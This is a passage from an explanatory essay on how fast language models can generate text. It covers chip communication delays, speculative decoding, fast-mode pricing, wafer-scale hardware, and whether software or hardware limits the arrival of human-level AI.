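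For the 70-billion-weight model, *R* is 42.4 milliseconds. *D* is 80 layers × 4 exchanges × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds. The table gives the results, with rounded times in milliseconds.

| H100 chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Total per token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 42.4 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 6.5 | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 162 |
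| 512 | 0.1 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 72 |

The first row is only for comparison, since the weights don't fit on one H100. Adding chips helps until the extra delay cancels the savings in reading time. Calculus puts this point at *N* = (*R*/*D*)<sup>2/3</sup>, which here is 26 chips. Substituting it into the formula gives the minimum time per token:

*t*<sub>min</sub> = 3*D*<sup>2/3</sup>*R*<sup>1/3</sup> − 2*D*

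This comes to 4.25 milliseconds per token, or 235 tokens per second (Erdil's table gives 234). That is nearly ten times the speed of the hypothetical single chip and about 28 times Steinhardt's figure for human thought. Buying more of the same chips would not make the same model run faster, because a 27th chip would slow it down.

The last row of the table shows how much the delay matters. Steinhardt estimated that an operator might spread a large model over 512 to 2,048 chips without wasting much of their capacity. On A100s, he expected a forward pass of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which also has 70 billion weights, to take about 0.7 milliseconds. Erdil's formula gives nearly 14 milliseconds with 512 of the faster H100s. Rings are a poor arrangement for so many chips. Erdil's more detailed model connects them in a tree instead, but still implies over 12 milliseconds of delay.

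The simple formula overestimates the speed of ordinary services. In April 2024 the fastest provider using Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second, where the formula allows 234, and the smaller Llama 3 8B at about 400, where it allows 966. One reason is that starting an exchange between chips takes time even before the first hop. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, reports that one standard method needs 30 microseconds to combine results among the eight H100s in one machine, even for a one-byte result.

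In his detailed model, Erdil assumes a faster method that takes 6.8 microseconds to start each exchange, plus 4 microseconds to launch each multiplication. With 320 of each per token, these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds. Unless it made several tokens per pass, the language model could not exceed about 290 tokens per second, even if reading and hops took no time. But these delays depend on the particular software and machines, and engineers can reduce them.

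*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that the delay between chips now matters more than how much data their links can carry, because large models send many small messages. More memory per chip would also help, since a model that fits on fewer chips needs fewer hops between them.

### How speed changes with model size and memory

For large models, the last term of the minimum-time formula is small, so the time per token is roughly proportional to *D*<sup>2/3</sup>*R*<sup>1/3</sup>. This leads to several rules of thumb.

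Doubling the memory bandwidth halves *R*, which multiplies the top speed by the cube root of two, an increase of about 26%. Storing each weight in half as many bits has the same effect. Erdil's evidence for the weak effect of bandwidth includes Groq's chips, which have up to 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but ran models only two to three times faster than the best Nvidia-based services in 2024. This is consistent with the cube-root relationship, which gives a speedup of about 2.9 times for 24 times the bandwidth.

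Halving the communication delay helps more, raising the top speed by up to 59%. Model designers can get the same benefit without new hardware by halving the number of exchanges. Google did this in its PaLM models by running two parts of each layer at the same time instead of one after the other. If the 70-billion-weight model had the same design, its top speed under the full formula would be 362 tokens per second instead of 235.

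Larger models are slower, but speed falls by a smaller factor than size grows. Erdil assumes that the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in one well-known series of models. Then *D*<sup>2/3</sup> grows with the sixth root of the number of weights and *R*<sup>1/3</sup> with the cube root, so the time per token grows with their product, the square root. A model with 100 times as many weights would therefore run at a tenth of the speed.

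Measurements fit this rule well. Google's fastest times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The largest model had 67 times as many weights as the smallest and took eight times as long, close to the square root of 67 (8.2). Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement, since his simple model leaves out several effects that seem to cancel each other out.

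The rule applies to *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. A mixture of experts can be large and still quick if the batch is small enough that many experts remain unused. In Erdil's detailed model, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 700 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, can reach 215 tokens per second with a batch of one and the trick described below. The dense Llama 3.1 405B can reach 122. The drawback of a batch of one is that each read of the weights serves only one request.

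Steinhardt's 125-fold speedup looks difficult on the hardware of the time because it would require more than 1,000 tokens per second, over four times the best speed in the worked example. Using a leaked description of GPT-4's design, Erdil calculated a maximum of 56 tokens per second on 173 chips, about seven times human speed. But the limit depends on engineering. If a hop took a tenth of a microsecond, the formula would allow the 70-billion-weight model about 1,010 tokens per second on 121 chips, or roughly 120 times human speed. This doesn't show whether anyone can build such hardware at a reasonable price.

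### Guessing several tokens ahead

A language model normally needs a separate pass to generate each token. *Speculative decoding* reduces the number of passes by using a second, much smaller model to draft tokens. If the small model proposes the next five tokens, the large model can check all five in one pass. The tokens already exist, so the chips can process them together, which is also why the model can read a prompt quickly. The pass takes barely longer than usual because the arithmetic circuits would otherwise be mostly idle.

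Checking the draft is easy if the large model always picks the most likely token. The program keeps the draft tokens before the first one that the large model would not have chosen, replaces that token with the large model's choice, and discards the rest.

Models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which requires a subtler test. Let *q* be the probability that the small model gave to a drafted token, and *p* the probability that the large model gives it. If *p* is at least *q*, the program accepts the token. Otherwise, it accepts the token with probability *p*/*q*. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gives a higher probability than the small one does. The final text has exactly the same statistics as text written by the large model alone, so its quality doesn't suffer.

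The gain depends on how often the guesses are right and how quickly the small model makes them. If the program accepts each token with probability *α* and the draft has *γ* tokens, Erdil's formula gives an average of (1 − *α*<sup>*γ*</sup>)/(1 − *α*) tokens per round. For *α* = 0.8 and *γ* = 5, this is 3.4. In the worked example, a round takes one pass of the large model, at 4.25 milliseconds, and five passes of an 8-billion-weight model, at about 1 millisecond each. The average is therefore 2.8 milliseconds per token, or roughly 360 tokens per second, compared with 235 for the large model alone.

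The speedup is only about 1.5-fold because the draft takes longer than the check. A larger model benefits more from the same assistant. In Erdil's detailed model, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at a slightly higher cost per token. Llama 3 70B goes from 69 to 95 tokens per second, a gain of 38%, although he gives the gain as 66% in his text. He chose these setups to balance speed against cost, so both models could run faster at a higher price.

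An acceptance rate of 80% is realistic. For pairs of Llama models, Erdil measured rates between 70% and 90%, depending on the models and the prompt. How To Scale Your Model reports that when DeepMind tried the method with Chinchilla, drafts of three or four tokens worked best for summarizing news, while longer drafts worked better for computer code, which is more predictable. The method therefore probably helps least when the large model's output is hard to predict, which may be the case for some of the most valuable steps in research.

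### What customers pay for speed

Some companies now sell speed. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its model Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reported that it was 2.5 times as fast as the standard service and cost six times as much, at $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. Anthropic's documentation page *Fast mode* says that customers get the same model with the same abilities, and that the newer Claude Opus 5.5 also runs up to 2.5 times as fast in this mode.

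By Steinhardt's rule, running 2.5 times faster should cost only about 1.6 times as much, since *k* is the square root of 2.5. The sixfold price doesn't refute the rule, because a company charges what customers will pay and the real cost is not public. Anthropic later charged $50 per million output tokens for fast mode with Opus 4.8, a third of its price for the previous two versions, so the original markup was probably a poor guide to the cost of speed.

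Pope thinks services like this mainly use smaller batches, perhaps with speculative decoding. With a smaller batch, the chips have fewer caches to read and less arithmetic to do, so each pass takes less time, but fewer customers share the cost of reading the weights. When Patel asked whether somebody could pay 100 times as much for a far faster answer, Pope said they could not on a given set of chips, because even a batch of one has to wait for the chips to read the weights. A very slow mode wouldn't be much cheaper, because once a batch is large enough, nearly all of the remaining cost comes from arithmetic and cache reading, which the chips do separately for every customer.

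## What faster chips have added, and where the limits lie

Customers can't get a far faster answer from a given set of chips, whatever they pay, but a company can speed up its model by moving it to a different kind of chip. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A new mode, Ultrafast, runs the model on Cerebras chips instead of graphics processors (GPUs) like Nvidia's. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), the model writes up to 750 tokens per second in this mode, up to 14 times as many as in the standard service.

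Cerebras (2026) kept the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as OpenAI's standard service, so the fast version isn't a smaller or compressed model. Ultrafast is therefore a fairly direct test of one step in Salamon and Bostrom's argument, that a software mind thinks faster on faster hardware. Sotala had worried that hardware was improving mainly in ways that wouldn't help a mind whose steps must run in sequence, but here the same mind gained about an order of magnitude in serial speed.

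Both figures are maximums. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes that OpenAI didn't explain how it measured them or how many requests reach them. The two figures together imply a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second, close to Pope's estimate of 50 for an ordinary service.

### Memory next to the arithmetic

Chipmakers normally print many chips on a round disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole and uses it as one chip. StorageReview lists its area as 46,225 square millimeters, equal to a square 21.5 centimeters on a side.

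The wafer has 900,000 small processors, or cores, and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, a fast type of memory, are spread among them. An H100 has only about 50 megabytes of SRAM. Each core reads the memory beside it, and all the cores can read at once, at a combined rate of 21 petabytes per second. That is about 6,400 times the rate at which an H100 reads its main memory.

The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example would fit on four wafers. If all the cores on a wafer worked together, reading every weight once would take 6.7 microseconds in total, compared with 42 milliseconds on a single H100.

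GPT-5.6 Sol is also too large for one wafer, so Cerebras gives each wafer a series of consecutive layers. Each wafer runs its layers and passes the resulting list of numbers to the next, and the last wafer produces a token. In the earlier example, GPUs that share every layer have to combine partial sums 320 times per token. Four wafers would need only three transfers, plus one to start the next token. The cores on each wafer still have to combine their partial sums, but over a distance of centimeters.

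Only one wafer at a time works on a given user's token, while the others can work on other users' tokens. Wafers beyond the number needed to hold the model therefore add capacity but don't make any single answer faster.

Reading the weights in 6.7 microseconds would allow about 150,000 tokens per second, but real speeds are far lower. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the essayist Gwern, discusses a test in which Cerebras ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second, or about 670 microseconds per token. Arithmetic accounts for little of that time, since a wafer working at full capacity would need only about 11 microseconds for it. The rest probably goes to moving results around and to periods when most of the cores have no work to do for that token. On-chip memory removes the main bottleneck of a GPU, but other delays then limit the speed.

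### Ninety times human speed

Steinhardt puts the human rate at about 8 tokens per second, which makes Ultrafast roughly 90 times as fast as a person and the standard service about 6 times as fast. These speeds seem to fit both parts of his forecast so far. His median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed for an efficiently run service, and he expected that operators could go much faster by paying more per token.

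The ratio of 90 measures only writing speed, not the number of tokens a task needs or the quality of the result. Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference* reports over 4,400 tokens per second for GPT-OSS-120B on a newer Cerebras machine. That is more than 500 times the human rate, but GPT-OSS-120B is much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol and a worse choice for hard problems.

The 14-fold speedup is easier to interpret because it compares a model with itself, but complete tasks speed up less. Cerebras timed both versions on GDP-Val, a test of professional work such as legal and financial documents, and Ultrafast was 5.6 times faster. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, it was 6.9 times faster.

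These results give a rough idea of how much of a task's time goes to things other than writing. Suppose a GDP-Val task took 100 minutes on the standard service, and about 88 of those minutes went to producing tokens. A 14-fold speedup would reduce the 88 minutes to 6.3. Tools and other delays would still take about 12 minutes, so the whole task would take about 18 minutes, 5.6 times faster than before. These delays would then take up almost two thirds of the time, and even an infinitely fast model could finish the task only 8.7 times faster than the standard one. If writing actually sped up less than 14-fold, the share of fixed delays was smaller and the ceiling is higher.

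Nat Ives, a regional director at Nvidia, described the same problem in Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse*. An agent's speed also depends on where its tools are and how it reaches them. Ordinary processors, networks and storage are often the slowest part of the system.

Cerebras reports in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) that Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed 78 hours and 27 minutes. The two models ran in different software and may have written different amounts of text, so the sevenfold difference can't be credited to the chips.

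### Faster answers from ordinary chips

OpenAI has since gained much of this speed without wafer-sized chips. At the end of September 2026, it introduced an Ultrafast mode for the larger model GPT-6 Astra, using Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, credits the speedup of up to eight times to better software for running the model. OpenAI used its own AI models to help write that software.

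*最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the top speed as 300 tokens per second, about 36 times Steinhardt's human rate. The speedup is up to eight times in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and up to six times for developers who connect their own programs.

New generations of GPUs help most when customers want fast answers. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, compared H100s with the GB300 NVL72, a newer Nvidia system that joins 72 GPUs in one rack. The newer system had 20 times the throughput at 40 tokens per second for each user, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second. This is probably because an H100 can reach the higher speed only with very small batches, which leave most of its arithmetic capacity idle. A company with newer GPUs can offer that speed to far more people at once.

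Smaller speedups are now common, and their price has fallen since Anthropic introduced its first fast mode. In November, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 can run up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the standard price. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called this "a remarkably good deal". OpenAI's *Fast mode* page lists the same terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. The doubled price is close to the 1.6-fold increase in cost that Steinhardt's rule implies.

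| Mode | Speed compared with standard | Price per token compared with standard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast (February 2026) | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fast | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | up to 8 times | 6 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast preview | up to 14 times | not announced |

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, also covers the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. A million output tokens cost $40 in standard mode and $120 in Ultrafast mode, but the Ultrafast price doubles to $240 in March 2027. Customers who can wait up to eight hours for eligible requests pay $24, a tenth of the Ultrafast price from March.

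A person thinking at Steinhardt's rate would process about 30,000 tokens an hour. GPT-6 Astra costs $300 per million output tokens in Ultrafast mode, so it would write that many for about $9, in a little under two minutes. At the standard price, they would cost $1.50. These figures exclude the cost of input text, which can be large for an agent that reads many files. Still, the faster mode could easily be worth its price to a company that is paying engineers while they wait for answers.

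### Changing the model instead

A developer can also gain speed by designing a smaller or more specialized model. In February 2026, six months before the Ultrafast preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller model for programming that also runs on Cerebras hardware. It writes more than 1,000 tokens per second, according to Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. Before Ultrafast, customers who wanted an almost immediate answer usually had to accept a model like this one.

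*Diffusion language models* depart further from the usual design, in which a model writes one token after another. A diffusion model starts with a whole block of blanks or random tokens and improves all of them over several passes. If it finishes a block of 256 tokens in 32 passes, it averages eight tokens per pass. The chips can process the whole block together, so each time they read the weights from memory, they apply them to many tokens, much as they do when an ordinary model processes a prompt.

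Diffusion models have passed 900 tokens per second, but with lower test scores than leading ordinary models. One difficulty is that a model can't base its choice of one token on the others it chooses in the same pass. Suppose it has to fill two blanks with the name of a city, and both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would fit. If it fills both blanks at once, it could produce "New Angeles". Extra passes can correct such mistakes, but they slow the model down.

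These models are weaker evidence for the argument from speed than Ultrafast is, because their quality changes along with their speed. They also help less with a problem like the 1,000-step proof, where most of the later steps make no sense until the earlier ones are right. But if researchers could close the gap in test scores, people could have much faster models without waiting for new chips.

### How far better memory could go

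The LIMINAL study, which Michael Davies and colleagues published in 2025, calculated how fast language models could run on current and future hardware. The researchers described each machine by its arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the delay when its chips synchronize, then worked out how long a model would need for each token. They left out most of the inefficiencies of real software, so their results are closer to upper limits on speed than to predictions.

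For a model with 405 billion weights on current memory, speed levels off near 750 tokens per second for each user. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast has the same top speed, but this is a coincidence, since Ultrafast uses a different kind of memory and OpenAI hasn't published the model's size.

At 750 tokens per second, each token takes 1.33 milliseconds. Llama 3.1 405B, a model of this size, has 126 layers, which leaves 10.6 microseconds per layer. Adding chips would shorten the time needed to read a layer's weights, but the chips would still have to exchange results several times per layer. Davies and colleagues found that faster memory brings little benefit unless each such synchronization takes only about one microsecond.

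They thought hardware with better memory and short enough delays could readily exceed 2,000 tokens per second per user, about 240 times Steinhardt's human rate. They expected 10,000 tokens per second to require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms. At that speed, a model with 126 layers would have only 0.8 microseconds for each layer, so even a single one-microsecond synchronization in each layer would take too long.

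Hardware makers have begun working to reduce these delays. The CS-4, which Cerebras introduced in 2026, sends data from one wafer to another in two microseconds. Cerebras says this allows more than 1,000 tokens per second on models with over 50 trillion weights.

A rough calculation suggests that short transfers alone wouldn't be enough. At four bits per weight, 50 trillion weights take up 25,000 gigabytes, which would fill about 570 wafers. Passing a token through all of them in turn would take more than 1.1 milliseconds in transfers, limiting the model to fewer than 900 tokens per second even before counting the time for arithmetic. Cerebras could go faster by having several wafers work on the same layer at once, producing more than one token per pass, or keeping some of the weights elsewhere, but each option has drawbacks.

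### Chip area, heat and the speed of light

The CS-4 uses the same wafer design as its predecessor, but SemiAnalysis explains that Cerebras doubled the clock speed by supplying far more power and improving the cooling. This doubled memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed, and should nearly double each user's tokens per second if nothing else limits it. Cerebras advertises speeds up to 30 times those of GPUs, but The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* notes that this figure comes from one model and that the company didn't name the GPU systems it used for comparison.

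Each wafer still has 44 gigabytes of memory, because a higher clock speed doesn't create room for more memory cells. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so 44 gigabytes need about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half of the wafer's four trillion. Adding memory would therefore leave less room for arithmetic. Cerebras can't make the chip larger either, because it already uses about the largest square that fits on a standard 30-centimeter wafer.

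Long texts make the shortage of memory worse. In Erdil's example, the cache for one request of 100,000 tokens took 36 gigabytes, which is most of a wafer's memory. An operator that wants many users to share such a machine has to buy more wafers, keep the texts short or store part of the cache in slower memory.

Higher clock speeds also produce more heat. The power that a circuit uses to switch is proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. Doubling the clock speed doubles this power if the voltage stays the same, and nearly triples it if the voltage has to rise by 20 percent.

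The Next Web cites an estimate of 120 to 140 kilowatts for a CS-4 rack, which holds three wafers. Even if all of that power went into the wafers, each square centimeter would give off only about 90 to 100 watts. This is more than ten times as much as the same area of a kitchen hot plate. The rack still uses roughly half as much power as comparable systems from AMD and Nvidia. Cooling is a serious engineering problem at these speeds, but the CS-4 shows that Cerebras's earlier machine had not reached the limit.

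The speed of light is a more distant limit. Light travels 400 kilometers in the time a model running at 750 tokens per second takes to produce one token. Even in one microsecond, it travels 300 meters, while neighboring chips in a rack are usually less than a meter apart. The delay between chips therefore comes mostly from the electronics and software that send and receive each message. Engineers could shorten this delay many times over before distance became the main obstacle.

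Distance matters much more within a single clock tick. At 100 billion ticks per second, light travels three millimeters per tick. A signal in a circuit covers perhaps half that, so it would need more than 140 ticks to cross a Cerebras wafer. A machine with a very fast clock would have to keep most of its communication within tiny areas or spend many ticks waiting for signals.

### Gwern's case for much faster models

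Gwern thinks today's speeds are far from any real limit. The Cerebras test mentioned above completed a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern lists ten ways to reduce that time. Some would change the hardware, through higher clock speeds with better cooling, chips designed for one specific model, or chips that compute with light. Others would reduce the work. Developers could create programming languages that need fewer tokens, train models to reason in fewer words, or remove parts of a model that contribute little. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if all of these together cut the time to about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold speedup.

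The CS-4, with its doubled clock speed, has since provided a modest example of one item on the list. Gwern imagines much faster chips, running at 100 billion ticks per second, or about 70 times the clock speed of an A100. They would sit in a pool of coolant and burn up at once if the cooling failed. At the same voltage, a chip running that fast would also give off about 70 times as much heat from switching, so Gwern is hardly exaggerating the need for coolant.

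If all of the original 1,500 milliseconds went into writing, the program was about 2,250 tokens long. A model would have to produce 225,000 tokens per second to write that many in 10 milliseconds, which is over 25,000 times Steinhardt's human rate. If the model had 80 layers, it would have 56 nanoseconds per layer for each token. Light travels 17 meters in that time, so physics doesn't rule this out, but current chips take many times longer just to exchange a message.

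Gwern doesn't expect a model to write that many tokens so quickly. The plan depends on writing the whole program in a handful of tokens, using a much smaller model whose layers have merged into a single mass of circuits. This makes the 10 milliseconds more believable, but much of the gain would come from doing less work per program. It's unclear how much of its ability a model would keep after these changes, especially on unsolved research problems. For those problems, it's safer to base a forecast on running the same model on better hardware, where the gains have been closer to tenfold than to a hundredfold.

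Gwern doubts that anyone would need to write complicated programs in so little time, but argues that speed can make up for a lack of intelligence in a contest. For example, a robot hand with a fast camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors without any insight into its opponent, by watching the person's hand and changing its own move before the person can notice.

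## Whether the first human-level AI waits on software or on hardware

Fast chips give a mind extra speed only if its owner has more computing power than the minimum the mind needs to run. Salamon and Bostrom expected such a surplus because they thought the software for human-level AI would come late. Several earlier writers had argued that AI mainly lacked hardware, and that the software would come soon after the hardware did.

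### The hardware argument

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made one of the best-known estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina because he knew how to program what it does. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times per second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so doing the retina's work takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second for the whole brain. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach that figure in the 2020s.

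Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which had beaten Kasparov in 1997 with about a thirtieth of that power. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply only a thirtieth of his brainpower to a problem as strange as chess. The check is loose, because if the brain were a thousand times more powerful than Moravec thought, it might seem just as plausible that Kasparov used one part in 30,000.

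Moravec also explained why nobody was building an artificial mind on a supercomputer. The largest experimental machines of 1998 were close to his figure, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He argued that nobody would use such a machine to imitate one person when real people cost much less. In his view, AI would not arrive until sufficiently powerful hardware was cheap, years after the first such machine was built.

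Shulman and Sandberg find the same argument in the work of Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of machine learning, who published his version in 1985, and in Vinge's. They summarize it like this:

1. Within several decades, computers more powerful than a human brain will be inexpensive.
2. Once they are, researchers will probably develop the software for human-level AI within another two decades.
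3. Therefore, human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

This summary only partly fits Vinge, who expected many false starts in developing the software. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), computer scientist Marcus Hutter describes a more optimistic version, in which a single computer matches a brain's computing power within 20 to 30 years and software does not lag far behind.

Critics such as the philosopher David Chalmers usually dispute the inference that cheap hardware will lead to the necessary software, since people can have a powerful computer without knowing how to program it.

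### How much hardware a human mind needs

By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, hardware fast enough for human-level AI already exists. An H100 performs ten times as many operations per second as he estimated for the brain, so if it rents for two dollars an hour, matching the brain's computing power would cost about 20 cents an hour.

Other estimates of the brain's computing power are far higher, especially those for emulating a brain in detail. Comparing the estimates with existing chips shows how much the choice between them matters. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts about 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Together, at full speed and low precision, these chips could perform about 4.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second.

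| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second | Brains these chips could match |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's comparison with the retina | 10<sup>14</sup> | 420 million |
| Common estimate used by Erdil | 10<sup>15</sup> | 42 million |
| Emulation of connections and firing times | 10<sup>18</sup> | 42,000 |
| Emulation that adds electrical currents | 10<sup>22</sup> | 4 |
| Emulation that adds the chemistry of metabolism | 10<sup>25</sup> | 0.004 |

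If 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second are enough, hardware has been sufficient for years, and whatever AI still lacks must be software or data. If a mind needs 10<sup>22</sup>, running one would take about a quarter of these chips, and hardware would be a severe limit. The table also overstates the chips' usable capacity, since they rarely reach full speed and an emulation might need more precise arithmetic.

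The lower estimates of the brain's computing power are more relevant to AI that doesn't copy a brain, but such a program could still need much more or much less than they suggest. Brain estimates are therefore a poor guide to when hardware became sufficient for AI, although most versions of the hardware argument depend on them.

### Why an early arrival should be gentle and a late one sharp

Shulman and Sandberg accepted that hardware would keep improving, but asked how much past improvements had helped AI. According to Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer*, better hardware had brought large improvements in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms. The growth of computing had also helped by drawing more talented people into computer science. In many areas, though, the link between hardware and AI progress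 was weak, and better software often produced bigger jumps.

Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. This comparison is hard to interpret because intelligence has no scale on which a billionfold increase would mean anything. It also came just two years before neural networks, an old idea, began to win image-recognition contests by wide margins once researchers trained them on graphics chips with large datasets.

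Sandberg explained the weak link by arguing that research is largely serial. New algorithms require rare insights, and 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten. Researchers also need the results of one experiment before they can design the next. If this holds AI back, progress should be slow, intermittent and hard to predict, however many computers there are.

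How fast the first human-level AI's total output can grow depends on which bottleneck holds it back. If hardware is the limit, the AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, perhaps the future equivalent of all of Google's servers. They will have little left for running more copies, so at first total output can grow only as fast as they get more hardware. If software is the limit, there will already be more computing power than the AI needs (a hardware overhang) when somebody supplies the last missing insight. Many copies can then run right away, and total output can jump at once.

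So optimists about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by gradual change, and pessimists should expect it late, followed by sudden change. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

He considered the late, sharp version dangerous because few people would be prepared after years of disappointment, and whoever was first would have a strong incentive to compromise on safety. Society could reduce the hardware surplus by slowing Moore's law, but he doubted anybody would want to. It could also invest in whole brain emulation, hoping it would arrive early and be limited by hardware. But if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck, emulation would have a hardware overhang too.

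A late but smooth transition is more plausible than Sandberg allowed. If chips stopped improving soon after they became sufficient, the software could be developed decades later and there would still be only a small surplus of hardware. Sandberg also treats the hardware requirement as fixed, but better algorithms lower it, and a developer with a very large computer can often reach a given ability earlier with cruder methods. The first developer to reach human level will therefore probably be one that uses a great deal of hardware, even if a lack of ideas had also been holding AI back.

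### What a ten-year surplus would buy

Suppose a budget buys just enough hardware to run one human-level AI at human speed, but the software arrives ten years later. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, it doubles five times during the delay, and the same budget then buys 32 times as much.

The simplest use of the surplus is to run 32 copies. By Steinhardt's rule, the owner could instead exchange *k*³ copies for one instance that runs *k*² times as fast. For *k*³ = 32, that instance would run about 10 times as fast.

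| Use of the 32-fold surplus | Instances | Speed of each | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only copies | 32 | human speed | 32 people's |
| Copies and speed | 4 | 4 times human speed | 16 people's |
| Only speed | 1 | 10 times human speed | 10 people's |

Ten times human speed is about 84 tokens per second, which several services already exceed. But reaching 100 times human speed by this rule requires a thousandfold surplus, which takes 20 years to build up at the same pace. Reaching 1,000 times takes 30 years, and delays between chips would probably have stopped the speedup by then. Language models would therefore have difficulty reaching Salamon and Bostrom's "far more than human speed" unless their hardware improves in serial speed as well as in price.

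An emulated brain would benefit more. Hanson expects its cost to rise in proportion to its speed, so the 32-fold surplus could run a single emulation at 32 times human speed.

The pace of hardware improvement matters as much as the length of the delay. If price-performance doubles only every four years, the surplus after a ten-year delay shrinks from 32-fold to less than sixfold, and the fastest single instance runs at about three times human speed. Sotala likewise found that the shape of hardware growth curves strongly affects how quickly digital minds can use their advantages.

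### Training takes far more computing power than running

Deep learning looks at first like a case where hardware is the bottleneck. The computing power used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold per year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the advance at the frontier to this growth. Over the period it covers, training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency 7.5-fold.

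Moravec's reason for expecting human-level AI to arrive only once hardware was cheap no longer applies. Companies will spend huge sums training one model because they can then run it for millions of customers.

This difference between training and running also means that limited hardware would not guarantee a gradual start. Running a model with *N* weights takes about 2*N* operations per token. Training takes about 6*N* per token, because the computer also has to work out how to change each weight. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, enough to run the finished model for 3*D* tokens.

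OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on about 300 billion tokens, which took as much computing power as 900 billion forward passes. Steinhardt calculated that this is enough for 3,400 years of thinking at the human rate of about 8 tokens per second, the equivalent of running 3,400 copies of GPT-3 at human speed for a year.

The number of weights cancels out of this calculation, so the ratio depends only on the amount of training text. That amount has grown a lot. Dwarkesh Patel and Han suggest in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) that large models now train on hundreds of trillions of tokens. By the same arithmetic, 100 trillion tokens would be about 1.1 million years of thinking. If the training took three months, the same chips could then run about 4.5 million copies at human speed. The real number would be lower, because chips do less arithmetic per second when they write text than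 when they train.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, reached a similar number by a different method. They estimated how many tokens OpenAI's computers could process in a day with GPT-5, and divided by the number a human worker effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. Epoch AI, which published the work, gives the result as about 7 million digital workers, though the figure in the article's summary is tens of millions. Both figures apply only to tasks the model can already do.

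AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario from 2025, predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Each would produce 500 words, or about 670 tokens, per second. GPT-5.6 Sol already reaches 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, so the speed is available. Running a million copies of a much more capable model at that speed is the harder part of the forecast.

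Sandberg's gentle scenario still makes sense for an emulated brain, which engineers would scan rather than train, or for a program that people write by hand. The makers of a trained AI, by contrast, may need every chip they own to create it, but they will then have room to run thousands or millions of copies. They can probably run even more, since the final training run uses only part of their hardware. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments, while running models for customers cost it about $1.8 billion.

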